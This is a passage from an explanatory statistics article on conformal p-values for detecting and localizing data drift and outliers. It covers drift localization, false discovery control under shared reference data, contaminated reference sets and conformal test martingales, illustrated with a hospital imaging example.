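where n_y is the number of reference observations in class y. The proof is the same as before, because the members of one class are exchangeable among themselves. With these p-values, the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α within each class. In the example, the p-value for "cancer" can't be lower than 1/11, or 0.09, so at α = 0.05 the label stays in every set. That makes the sets less informative, but ten cases are too few to rule cancer out at that level. Ruling out a class at the 5% level takes at least 19 reference observations from it.

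Class-conditional p-values also remain valid under label shift if the scoring function is fixed in advance. When cancer becomes more common but looks the same as before, a new cancer case is still exchangeable with the old ones. A hospital could also define classes by scanner type, comparing each image only with reference images from the same type of scanner, or by whether an image was taken before or after some date.

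### Valid tests that detect nothing

The proof limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee power, which depends on the score. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of scores that are random noise. The prediction sets still contain the true label at the target rate, but they are random selections of labels, large enough to reach that rate.

A score with the wrong sign can be even worse. If a user forgets to reverse a classifier's confidence, ordinary images get the highest scores and uncertain ones the lowest. The test is still valid, but a shift that makes the classifier less certain pushes the p-values toward 1, so alarms become rarer than before the shift.

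A constant score is valid too. Every observation ties with all the others, so the original formula always gives p = 1 and the test never raises an alarm. With random tie-breaking, p equals U, a random number independent of the data.

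## How can conformal prediction find the samples that have drifted?

Drift localization compares two windows of data, one from before a change and one from after it, and identifies which samples in either window have drifted. Hinder and colleagues (2026) apply conformal prediction to this task by treating the time window as a label. A classifier learns to predict each sample's window, and a conformal prediction set contains the windows the sample could plausibly have come from. If the set leaves out a window, the method marks the sample as drifting.

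### Why excluding a window is evidence of drift

If both windows hold the same number of images, an unaffected image is equally likely to come from either one, so even a perfect classifier cannot rule out a window. But an image from a newly installed scanner almost certainly comes from the later window, so a good classifier can rule out the earlier one.

A small conformal p-value for a window means that few images from that window look as unlike it as this one does. The image may still have a substantial probability of coming from that window. Suppose one kind of image makes up 2% of the earlier window and 3% of the later one, so an image of this kind has a 60% chance of coming from the later window. If the classifier has learned this, and gives all other images a probability near 50%, only 2% of the earlier images look this much like later ones. The p-value for the earlier window is then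 about 0.02, so the method excludes that window at the 5% level. The alarm is correct because this kind of image has become more common, even though 40% of such images are from the earlier window.

### The algorithm

The procedure works as follows for n samples from both windows together.

1. Draw n times from the samples with replacement. This is a bootstrap sample, which contains some samples several times and leaves others out.
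2. Train a classifier on the bootstrap sample to predict the window. For a sample x and a window c, it outputs a probability f(c | x).
3. Give each left-out sample a score for each window, 1 − f(c | x), which is high if the sample looks unlike that window.
4. For each left-out sample and each window c, compute p_c = (1 + number of other left-out samples from c that score at least as high) / (1 + number of other left-out samples from c).
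5. Keep the smallest of these p-values.
6. Repeat all this with new bootstrap samples, and give each sample the median of the values it has collected.

Step 4 uses the class-conditional p-value from the previous section, with windows as the classes. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that this p-value is valid for any division into categories that doesn't depend on the reference data. The samples left out of the bootstrap can serve as the reference data here because the classifier has never seen them.

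The algorithm in the conference proceedings differs only in that it computes p-values for the training samples and uses the left-out ones just as a reference. Hinder and colleagues present this as a gain in efficiency. But a training sample is not exchangeable with the left-out ones, for the same reason that reused training images failed as reference data in the previous section. If the classifier has memorized its training data, a training image can get the smallest possible p-value whether or not it has drifted. A revised version of the paper changes this step, and the analysis below applies to the algorithm that tests left-out samples.

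Any classifier can supply the probabilities, but some classifiers are useless for this purpose. A decision tree that grows until each leaf contains samples from only one window outputs only zeros and ones. Every left-out sample that it assigns to the later window then gets the same p-value for the earlier one, so the procedure can't separate drifting samples from unaffected ones. The tree has to stop growing earlier, while its leaves still contain samples from both windows.

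### An example with two images

Suppose one bootstrap sample leaves out images A and B, along with nine other images from each window. The classifier gives the nine earlier images these probabilities of being from the later window:

0.31, 0.38, 0.42, 0.45, 0.48, 0.51, 0.54, 0.58, 0.63.

For the nine later images, the probabilities are:

0.37, 0.44, 0.47, 0.50, 0.53, 0.56, 0.61, 0.66, 0.91.

The example compares A and B only with these eighteen images to keep the arithmetic simple. The p-value for the earlier window counts the earlier images whose probability is at least as high as the tested image's. The p-value for the later window counts the later images whose probability is at least as low.

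| Image | Probability of "later" | p-value for "earlier" | p-value for "later" | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.52 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 0.40 |

A looks more like a later image than any of the earlier images does, so it has the lowest p-value possible with nine reference images. B is ordinary for both windows.

Now suppose A's smallest p-values from five bootstraps are 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, and B's are 0.40, 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40. The medians are 0.10 for A and 0.40 for B. At the 10% level, three of the five bootstraps flag A, so the median flags it too. Hinder and colleagues describe the median as a majority vote among tests.

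### Why a ranking needs fewer samples than a test of groups

In the earlier example of a hospital with 60 held-out images, a decision tree with ten leaves had only 6 images to test in each leaf. The conformal method can use the same tree and images, but it compares each leaf's predicted probability with those of all 30 held-out images from a window, whichever leaves they fall in. The smallest possible p-value for a new image is therefore 1/31, or 0.032, whether the tree has ten leaves or fifty.

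This works because the classifier has already reduced each image to one number. The held-out images are needed only to estimate how that number is distributed in each window, which takes no more data for images with a million pixels than for images with ten. The hospital can therefore use more of its images for training. Hinder and colleagues illustrate this with single decision trees on 500 images, varying how many they held out. The AUCs were low, between about 0.48 and 0.60, so despite the gain, a single tree still wasn't good at finding the drifted samples.

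The comparison with groups is also somewhat unfair because the test of ten leaves corrected for ten chances of a false alarm, but the conformal method does not correct for testing every image. Even if each p-value is valid, 60 unaffected images will produce three false alarms on average at the 5% level.

### What the smallest p-value guarantees

Hinder and colleagues write that their method provides formal guarantees, but they don't derive the resulting false alarm rate. The derivation below is not in their paper. It starts with a single bootstrap and uses only the argument for conformal p-values from the previous section.

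If nothing has drifted, the false-alarm rate can be 10% at the nominal 5% level. The two probabilities for an image add up to 1, so the images that look least like the earlier window look most like the later one. The p-value for "earlier" is at most α at one end of this scale, and the p-value for "later" is at most α at the other. Each has a probability of up to α of being that small, and they almost never both are, so the smaller p-value is at most α with a probability of up to about 2α. The method is in effect a two-sided test that omits the usual doubling of the p-value.

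Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of windows fixes this. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, describe this Bonferroni rule as the simplest way to combine p-values whose dependence is unknown. With two windows, the hospital would double the smaller p-value.

The argument needs another step when some samples have drifted and others haven't. Take an image from the later window. Its p-value for that window is valid, because it is exchangeable with the other left-out images from the same window. Its p-value for the earlier window has no such justification. But unaffected images have the same distribution in both windows, and they make up the same share of each, which we can call ν. The probability that a later image is unaffected and has a p-value of at most α for the earlier window is therefore the same as it would be for an earlier image, which is at most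 α. Adding the two windows gives

P(unaffected and smallest p-value ≤ α) ≤ 2α.

Dividing by the share of unaffected images gives their false-alarm rate:

P(smallest p-value ≤ α | unaffected) ≤ 2α/ν.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same division to bound the error of a prediction set within a subgroup. At the 5% level, the bound is 10.9% if 110 of 120 images are unaffected and 12.4% if 402 of 500 are.

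A very good classifier can reach this bound. Suppose 90% of the images have drifted and the classifier assigns them to the correct window with near certainty, while it gives the unaffected 10% probabilities around one half. Among the earlier images, the unaffected ones are the 10% that look least like the earlier window. An unaffected image therefore has a p-value between 0 and 0.10 for that window, and the same holds for the later window. The two p-values add up to about 0.10, so one of them is almost always at or below 0.05. The method therefore flags practically every image, including the unaffected ones. Doubling the p-values would reduce the false-alarm rate only to about 50%.

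A hospital that knows when it took each image could avoid the factor of 2 by computing only the p-value for the window that the image did not come from. The false-alarm rate for unaffected images would then be at most α/ν. But the hospital would miss some drifting images. If a type of image has become rare but hasn't disappeared, its few examples in the later window look like earlier images, and only a test against their own window can flag them.

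### An average over samples

In their 2024 survey, Hinder and colleagues state the null hypothesis for a single point as "The data point x is not affected by drift". The bound above controls the average false alarm rate over all unaffected samples, not the rate for each such point, so some kinds of image may have a much higher rate than others. Vovk illustrates the problem with a method that is valid at the 5% level but errs for 10% of men and 0% of women.

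No method can give a useful guarantee for every point when the data are continuous. Vovk proves this for prediction sets, as do Angelopoulos and colleagues, and the same argument works for localization. Suppose an image x has drifted, and imagine a second world where exact copies of x make up one in a trillion images in both windows. If the exact image x otherwise has probability zero, it counts as unaffected in the second world, because any copy is equally likely to come from either window. But a few hundred images from the second world will almost certainly contain no copy apart from x itself, so they look just like data from the first. A test that flags x with probability at most α in the second world can therefore flag it with probability barely above α in the first, where x has drifted.

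The hospital can get a guarantee for groups of images, such as those from each scanner type, if it chooses the groups in advance. But each group then needs enough left-out images of its own, which brings back much of the data shortage that affects grouping-based tests.

### What the median costs

A majority vote among tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate can have a higher false-alarm rate than any of them. For example, if there are three tests and exactly two of them always raise false alarms together, the majority vote raises a false alarm on 7.5% of data sets.

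Suppose we have any number of valid p-values, and let F be the share of them that are at most α. The average of F over repeated data sets is at most α. If the median p-value is at most α, then F is at least 1/2. Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative quantity with average m reaches a level a with a probability of at most m/a, so F reaches 1/2 with a probability of at most 2α. The median is therefore at most α with a probability of at most 2α, so it may need doubling to be a valid p-value.

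This is a special case of a rule that Vovk and Wang credit to Rüger. For K p-values with any dependence between them, K/k times the kth smallest is also a valid p-value. Using the average instead of the median doesn't remove the factor of 2, because the average also needs doubling in the worst case. Vovk and Wang note that such rules can be applied in layers, though the result may be overly cautious. In the drift algorithm, one factor of 2 comes from the minimum over windows and another from the median over bootstraps, so guaranteed control requires multiplying the final value by 4. It also requires dividing by ν if the guarantee is to hold for the unaffected samples alone.

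The worst case is probably rare. Suppose nothing has drifted and an image has 20 smallest p-values, one from each bootstrap, each with a 10% chance of being at most 0.05. If the bootstraps were independent, the chance that at least half of them flag the image would be less than 1 in 100,000. It would be 10% if all 20 always agreed, and 20% in the worst possible arrangement. Real bootstraps are somewhere in between, because they share much of their training data and can learn the same accidental pattern. *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (2019) proves a validity bound for prediction sets built from bootstraps, and cites evidence that aggregated conformal methods tend to be conservative, making fewer errors than their nominal level allows.

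*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) lists a less conservative rule for exchangeable p-values, which applies to repeated bootstraps because their order is arbitrary. The user recomputes the median after each new p-value and reports twice the lowest of these running medians. The result is never higher than twice the final median, and it remains valid as long as the user keeps the p-values in the order the bootstraps produced them.

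Another option is to replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so high values are evidence against it. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other. *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (2026) calls this an important advantage, since aggregated methods based on p-values may be only approximately valid. By Markov's inequality, an alarm at the 5% level requires an e-value of at least 20.

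A hospital could also estimate the false-alarm rate directly by repeatedly shuffling the window labels, rerunning the whole procedure and counting the images that fall below the threshold. This estimate would include the effects of both the minimum and the median. But shuffling simulates the case where nothing has drifted, so it doesn't capture the extra false alarms caused when drifting samples make the unaffected ones look unusual.

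### How many samples a valid alarm takes

An ordinary bootstrap leaves out about 37% of the samples. With windows of 60 images, that is about 22 per window, so the smallest possible p-value is about 1/23, or 0.043. An image can pass the nominal 5% level, but if nothing has drifted, this happens by chance in about 2 of 23 cases, or 8.7%. Doubling the p-values to account for the two windows raises the smallest possible value to 0.087, so no image can pass, however strongly it has drifted.

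Using more bootstraps makes the median p-value more stable and makes it more likely that every image is left out at least once. With 10 bootstraps, about one of the 120 images would never be left out, so it would get no p-value. With 20, there is only about a 1% chance that some image is never left out. But more bootstraps can't lower the smallest possible p-value, because the median can't be lower than the lowest p-value that goes into it.

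Smaller bootstrap samples leave out more images. A sample of 40 draws leaves out about 43 images per window, and the doubled p-value can be as low as 0.045. But the classifier then learns from only about 34 different images.

An image's p-value can pass the 5% level after multiplication by 4 only if the image is compared with at least 79 left-out images, which requires about 215 images per window with ordinary bootstraps. With 250 per window, the smallest possible p-value after multiplication is about 0.043. If a fifth of the images have drifted, dividing by the unaffected share raises it to about 0.053, just above the 5% level. These figures are for worst-case guarantees on one image at a time. Limiting the share of false alarms among all flagged images is a further problem.

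### How well the method ranks drifting images

Hinder and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images, with 500 runs on each. They used two classifiers, a decision tree and a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network). They compared it with methods including kdq-trees, LDD-DIS and two versions of their earlier approach, one with decision trees and a permutation test and one with a random forest.

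Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and the methods used the raw pixels. NINCO contains photographs of objects outside the categories of the ImageNet data set. For these, the methods used features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. In each run, the researchers picked one category at random as the unaffected data, another that appeared only before the change, and a third that appeared only after it. Each of the two windows held 60 images, and 10 of the 120 images were drifting.

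The conformal method outperformed the alternatives on both data sets, especially with the neural network. Hinder and colleagues conclude that it can essentially solve these two tasks. Both tasks are fairly easy, however, because entire categories disappear and new ones replace them.

A third benchmark, Fish-Head, tests a subtler change. It uses ten ImageNet categories, including churches, golf balls and a fish called the tench. The researchers sorted the tench photographs by hand, by whether the fish's head points left or right. One direction appears only before the change and the other only after it, while the other nine categories stay the same. The share of tench photographs doesn't have to change, so counting the photographs in each category may not reveal the shift.

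Each Fish-Head window held 250 images, and 98 of the 500 images were drifting. The researchers needed these larger windows because no method did better than chance with fewer images. The conformal method with decision trees performed best. With the neural network, which had done best on the other two data sets, the conformal method only matched the older model-based methods. A simple analysis showed that linear boundaries in the DINOv2 features can separate the two kinds of drifting image and the unaffected ones, so the difficulty seems to be learning those boundaries from a few hundred examples. Hinder and colleagues leave small samples, especially those with few drifting images, to future work.

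All these comparisons use AUC, which measures ranking and not control of false alarms. Multiplying every p-value by 4 would leave the AUC unchanged. With 60 images per window, a method could reach a perfect AUC of 1 even though no image could pass the 5% level after doubling. A high AUC also doesn't require exchangeability, so the published results don't show whether it is safe to compute p-values for training samples.

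When few images have drifted, the top of the list can also include many unaffected images even if the AUC is high. With 10 drifting images and 110 unaffected ones, an AUC of 0.95 means that an average of 5.5 unaffected images rank above each drifting one. A hospital that inspected only the ten highest-ranked images could therefore miss several of the drifting ones.

These tests also relied on dividing the windows at the right date. If a hospital divides them too early, images from before the change appear in both windows, which makes it harder to exclude the later window for those images. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues therefore recommend first using a drift detector that estimates the date of the change accurately.

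Finding where drift occurred can take more data than detecting it, even when the possible locations are known in advance. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) simulated data with five categories, two of which drifted. With 500 samples in each window, the drift test decisively rejected the null hypothesis, but the procedure identified exactly the two drifted categories in only 61% of runs. This rose to 83% with 1,000 samples per window and 98% with 5,000.

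## What goes wrong when many samples share the same reference data?

The guarantee for a conformal p-value covers one new observation and is an average over all the reference sets a user might have collected. But a hospital might collect one reference set and compare thousands of images with it. If that set is unrepresentative by chance, it pushes all the p-values in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out. The hospital's actual false-alarm rate can then differ from the nominal rate, and some standard ways of combining p-values fail.

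### The false-alarm rate of one reference set

Suppose a hospital has 99 reference images and tests at the 5% level. A new image raises an alarm if it scores above the fifth-highest reference score. The true false-alarm rate is the probability that an ordinary image exceeds that score, so it depends on which reference images were drawn. Bates and colleagues use a result from Vovk's 2012 paper to describe how this rate varies from one reference set to another. If the reference images are independent draws and no scores are tied, the rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where n is the number of reference images, α is the test level, and k is α(n + 1) rounded down. In this example the distribution is Beta(5, 95), whatever the model.

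This distribution has a mean of 5%, matching the guarantee, and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About one hospital in ten would have a true rate above 7.9%, and about one in ten would have a rate below 2.5%. At 7.9%, a service that reads 10,000 ordinary images a month would average 790 false alarms a month instead of 500 for as long as it keeps the same reference images. With 999 reference images, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points, and only one hospital in ten has a rate above 5.9%.

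Marginal validity means that the false-alarm rate is at most α on average over possible reference sets. Reference-conditional validity means that the rate is at most α for the specific reference set being used. Any reference set could be very unrepresentative by chance, so a method can guarantee conditional validity only with high probability, such as for 90% of reference sets.

For a single test level, a hospital can get this kind of guarantee by lowering its threshold. To keep its actual false-alarm rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of reference sets, it should raise an alarm only when p ≤ 0.02 with 99 reference images, or p ≤ 0.041 with 999. Stricter levels need more data because the spread of the actual rate relative to α shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα). At the 1% level, even 999 reference images leave a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, almost a third of the nominal rate.

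### Why the p-values are dependent

If the reference scores happen to be low, every new image looks stranger than it should, and all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues calculate how strongly the p-values depend on each other as a result. With n reference images and no ties, the p-values of two ordinary images behave as if the second were a copy of the first with probability 1/(n + 2), and an independent draw otherwise. Their correlation is therefore 1/(n + 2), and it stays the same if we apply the same transformation to both, such as a logarithm.

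With 99 reference images, the correlation between any two p-values is about 0.01. But a batch of 300 images contains 44,850 pairs, and the small correlations add up. If all 300 images are ordinary, 15 raise false alarms on average at the 5% level. The standard deviation of the number of false alarms would be 3.8 if the p-values were independent, but it is 7.5 when they share 99 reference images.

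Sharing reference data is a problem for Fisher's combination test, a popular way to test a whole batch at once. The test computes −2 Σ log pᵢ from the m p-values, which is large when many of them are small. If the p-values are independent and uniform, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, whose mean is 2m. Sharing n reference observations barely changes the mean but multiplies the variance by about 1 + m/n, so the sum exceeds the usual threshold too often.

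Bates and colleagues derive the resulting false-alarm rate for large samples. At the nominal 5% level, it is 5.8% if the batch is a tenth the size of the reference set, 12.2% if they are the same size and 20.5% if the batch is three times as large. It approaches 50% as the batch grows relative to the reference set. These rates are averages over reference sets, and some sets do much worse. When the batch is three times as large, the worst tenth of reference sets each produce false alarms on at least 71.7% of ordinary batches.

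If c is the usual chi-square threshold, the corrected threshold is

c √(1 + m/n) − 2m (√(1 + m/n) − 1).

With 100 reference images and a batch of 300, the uncorrected threshold c is about 658 and the corrected one is about 716. The correction doubles the threshold's distance from the mean of 600, to match the doubled standard deviation. This brings the average false-alarm rate back to 5% for large samples, but it doesn't control the rate for each reference set. By the same theory, a tenth of reference sets still have a rate above 14%.

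### Limiting the share of false alarms

Suppose 100 of 10,000 images come from a faulty scanner and a test at the 5% level flags all of them. It also flags about 495 ordinary images, so about 83% of the alarms are false. The false discovery proportion is the share of flagged observations that are false alarms, or zero when nothing is flagged. Its average over repeated data sets is the false discovery rate.

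The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a target α. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m. It then flags the k observations with the lowest p-values. Suppose ten images have these p-values:

0.002, 0.009, 0.034, 0.036, 0.080, 0.21, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62, 0.90.

With a target of 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. The fourth p-value is below its limit of 0.04, and no later p-value meets its limit, so the procedure flags the first four images. It flags the third even though its p-value of 0.034 is above its limit of 0.03. The Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, would use 0.01 for every image and flag only two. The limit of 0.04 fits the 10% target because, if all ten images were ordinary, about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 of them would have p-values of at most 0.04,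 and 0.4 is 10% of four.

This procedure still works under positive dependence. A false alarm raises the false discovery rate most when it is the only image on the list, so dependence would be harmful if it made an ordinary image's p-value small when the others are large. Shared reference data have the opposite effect. When low reference scores give an ordinary image a small p-value, the other p-values tend to be small too, so the list is longer and the false alarm is a smaller share of it. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values have the exact form of positive dependence that an earlier theorem requires. Each ordinary image then contributes at most α/m to the false discovery rate, so the rate is at most α times the share of ordinary images in the batch.

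So if 30% of the images are outliers, the bound is 0.7α, and the procedure is stricter than necessary. Storey's correction estimates the share of ordinary images from the number of large p-values and raises the limits accordingly. It can fail under positive dependence in general, but Bates and colleagues prove that it works for conformal p-values. Neither result covers the localization algorithm in the previous section, where the tested images also serve as reference data for each other.

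The smallest possible p-value still limits what the procedure can detect. With 999 reference images, a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10%, no p-value is below 0.001, while the limit for the kth smallest is k/10,000. The procedure therefore flags either nothing or at least ten images, so it can never flag just one outlier. It can work very well when outliers are more common and the score is good. In a demonstration by Hennhöfer and colleagues with 1,000 reference observations and a target of 20%, it found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

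The false discovery rate is an average, so the proportion of false alarms in any one batch can be much higher. The guarantee also fails if a user looks at the results and then changes the target to get a longer list. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) solves both problems by simulation. The joint distribution of ordinary conformal p-values depends only on n and m, so the method draws n + m random numbers, computes p-values from them and repeats this many times. The simulations give a curve that, with 90% probability, stays above the number of false alarms at every threshold simultaneously. If a hospital flags 40 images at a threshold where the curve's value is 12, it can say with 90% confidence that at most 30% of its alarms are false, even if it chose the threshold after seeing the data.

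### Adjusting p-values for an unlucky reference set

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can use many different thresholds, so lowering one threshold in advance isn't enough to make it reference-conditional. Bates and colleagues instead adjust every possible p-value. A new score has a p-value of at most i/(n + 1) exactly when it is above the ith-highest reference score. Across reference sets, the true probability that an ordinary observation scores this high has the same distribution as the ith-smallest of n uniform random numbers. The method finds limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with 90% probability, all n sorted random numbers are below their limits. It then replaces the p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

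The simplest set of limits adds the same amount to every p-value, about 0.039 with 1,000 reference observations. The smallest possible p-value then rises from 0.001 to 0.040, so this adjustment is nearly useless for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A better set, based on a generalization of Simes' inequality, raises the smallest p-value only to 0.0046 and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. Bates and colleagues recommend a version that they tune by simulation. It is about as good for the smallest p-values and better for moderate ones.

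These adjusted p-values are independent of each other given the reference data, so users can put them into any procedure designed for independent p-values. The adjustment reduces power. The table shows results from experiments that used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with Storey's correction and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The 90th percentile is taken across reference sets, so one set in ten has a higher false discovery rate than the value shown.

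| Data set | 90th percentile, ordinary p-values | 90th percentile, adjusted | Outliers found, ordinary p-values | Outliers found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Space shuttle sensors | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The ordinary p-values kept the average rate close to or below 20% on all four data sets. The adjustment removes almost no detections when outliers are obvious, but it removes more than three quarters of them on the digits. The digits data set had only about 1,100 reference observations, and the adjustment more than quadruples the smallest p-values, which the procedure relies on. A hospital that can collect more reference images may prefer to do that, because the true rates then vary less and the adjustment removes fewer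 detections.

### Testing a batch or naming its outliers

A hospital deciding whether to recheck a model may only need to know whether this month's images have shifted, not which images are responsible. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) shows that the first question can be much easier to answer, because many weak signals can add up even if no single image stands out.

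Several tests can check the null hypothesis that a batch contains no outliers. The Simes test rejects it exactly when the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag at least one observation, so it works best for a few extreme outliers. Fisher's test, with the corrected threshold, is better for many weak ones. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test is equivalent to averaging the conformal p-values. The p-values of ordinary observations average about 0.5. With 100 reference images and a batch of 100, the test rejects at the 10% level if the average is at most 0.453. A rule that assumed nothing about how the p-values depend on each other would require an average of at most 0.05.

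A larger batch helps only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the error from the reference data. With 100 reference images, even an infinitely large batch would raise the limit on the average only to 0.468.

Magnani and colleagues tested the methods on particle-collision data, with 1,000 reference events and batches of 10,000. When 500 events in a batch were outliers, the Simes test detected their presence in 4% of runs, compared with 68% for Fisher's test and 64% for the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test. With 1,000 outliers, the rates were 54%, 97% and 98%, respectively.

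In the same experiments, trying several models and tests and reporting the most striking result raised a false alarm in 47% of batches without outliers, at a nominal level of 10%. Magnani and colleagues avoid this by choosing the model and test with separate tuning data, without revealing which of the remaining observations are reference data and which are new. With this automatic choice, the false-alarm rate was 5%, and the test detected 69% of the batches with 500 outliers.

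A batch test can also give a lower bound on the number of outliers, through closed testing. Suppose a test at the 10% level rejects every subset of more than 380 images from a batch of 400. If there were fewer than 20 outliers, the ordinary images would form one of these subsets, and a valid test would reject it with probability at most 10%. The hospital can therefore say with 90% confidence that at least 20 images are outliers, without knowing which ones. Shortcuts avoid the need to test every subset. In the collision data with 1,000 outliers, the median lower bound was 620 with the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test and 12 with the Simes test.

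A batch can be unusual even when every image in it looks ordinary. In one experiment, Magnani and colleagues generated ordinary observations in groups of three and kept only the one closest to a model's decision boundary. The scores of these "outliers" varied less than those of typical observations. The Simes, Fisher and Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney tests were ineffective, but a rank test that first estimated the distribution of the outliers' scores could detect them.

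A hospital may also want to tolerate a few outliers. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) tests whether the share of outliers in a data set exceeds a chosen limit. It also proves that users can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results from several data sets.

### Outliers in the reference data

Suppose 30 of a hospital's 999 reference images come from a faulty scanner and score higher than the 969 ordinary ones. At the 5% level, an image must score above the 50th-highest reference score to raise an alarm. That is the 20th-highest score among the ordinary images, so the false-alarm rate falls to 20/970, or 2.1%. New images from the faulty scanner still raise alarms. But at the 1% level, a new faulty image has to score above the tenth-highest of the 30 faulty reference images, which happens only about 32% of the time.

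Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general bound. With n₀ ordinary reference observations and n₁ outliers, the false-alarm rate is at most

α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the average share of the reference outliers that score at or below the alarm threshold. In the example F is 0, and the bound is again 2.1%. The contamination can raise the false-alarm rate only if F exceeds 1 − α, which means that outliers tend to score lower than ordinary images. Even if all 30 had the lowest scores, the bound would rise only to 5.15%.

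*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes the usual outcome as failing safe, since the user loses power instead of getting extra false alarms. It warns that this may not hold if outliers also get into the data used to train the scoring function. When Bashari and colleagues contaminated the training data too, average false-alarm rates stayed below the target, but the models became worse at telling outliers from normal data.

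The loss of power can be large. On six image data sets with 5% of the reference data contaminated, the false-alarm rate was 0.4% against a target of 1%, and the test would have found almost twice as many outliers with a clean reference set. Discarding the top 5% of reference scores, which breaks the guarantee as shown earlier, raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%.

A safer method is to have people check the 50 highest-scoring reference images and remove only the true outliers. With 5% contamination, this found 79% more outliers than using the uncleaned reference set, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Labeling 50 random images and using only the ordinary ones as reference data took the same effort but found no outliers, because 50 images are too few for a test at the 1% level.

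Contamination has a milder effect on a batch test that averages p-values. If a share ε of the reference data and a share θ of the batch are outliers of the same kind, the expected drop in the average p-value is proportional to θ − ε. With 3% contamination, a batch with 10% outliers therefore looks about the same as a batch with 7% outliers would against clean reference data. But if the batch also has 3% outliers, the expected drop is zero and the test can't detect the faulty scanner. A monitoring system can cause this contamination by adding new observations to its reference data.

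## How can a stream be watched without false alarms piling up?

A hospital that tests each day's images at the 5% level will eventually get a false alarm. If nothing changes and the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 99% after 90 days. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, gives this as a reason that classical tests designed for a fixed sample work poorly on streams.

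The hospital could spread the 5% over all future days, for example by testing day n at the level 0.05/(n(n + 1)). These levels add up to at most 5% however long the stream runs. But the level on day 100 is about 0.000005, and a conformal p-value can't be that low with fewer than about 200,000 reference images. The rule also raises no alarm during a month of moderately strange days if no single day is extreme. A conformal test martingale instead accumulates evidence across observations and compares the total with a single limit.

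### P-values that don't depend on each other

In the previous section, all new images shared one reference set, which made their p-values dependent. Adding each observation to the reference data after testing it removes this dependence. The p-value of observation t is then based on the rank of its score among the first t scores.

An example with three observations shows why the p-values are independent. If the scores differ, the observations can arrive in six orders, which are equally likely under exchangeability. The second observation has two possible ranks among the first two, and the third has three possible ranks among all three. Each order gives a different pair of ranks, so each pair has probability 1/6, which equals 1/2 × 1/3, as independence requires. The same counting works for a stream of any length. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that independence also holds when the scoring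 function is refitted at every step, as long as it treats all the observations so far alike. With random tie-breaking, the p-values are independent and exactly uniform between 0 and 1.

The argument depends on the reference data growing, so martingales that keep a fixed reference set need a different argument for their guarantee. Harmless patterns in the order of arrival, such as older women coming in the morning, can still cause alarms, so *Retrain or not retrain* suggests adding new observations in shuffled batches.

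### Betting on the p-values

Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Before each observation, the gambler chooses a betting function f, which assigns a multiplier of zero or more to every possible p-value and averages exactly 1 between 0 and 1. After the observation, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by f(p). Under exchangeability the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. The wealth after n observations,

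Mₙ = f₁(p₁) × f₂(p₂) × … × fₙ(pₙ),

is a conformal test martingale.

The gambler may use earlier p-values to choose the next bet, but not the earlier observations themselves. If the scores so far happen to be low for their distribution, the next p-value is likely to be small, and a gambler who knew this could profit even without a shift.

Ville's inequality limits how often a fair game makes the gambler rich. For any α between 0 and 1,

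P(Mₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches 20. Every bet is fair, so average wealth stays at 1, and by Markov's inequality at most 5% of streams can reach 20. If the hospital sets its alarm at a wealth of 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if it checks the wealth after every image for years.

A simple betting function is f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε lies between −2 and 2. With a negative ε, the gambler bets on small p-values, which come from strange observations. With ε = −2 the multiplier is 2 − 2p, so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies wealth by 1.9 and a p-value of 0.95 cuts it to a tenth. If five observations in a row have p-values of 0.05, the gambler's wealth goes from 1 to 1.9, 3.6, 6.9, 13.0 and 24.8, and the alarm comes at the fifth. Each p-value alone would be only just significant at the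 5% level.

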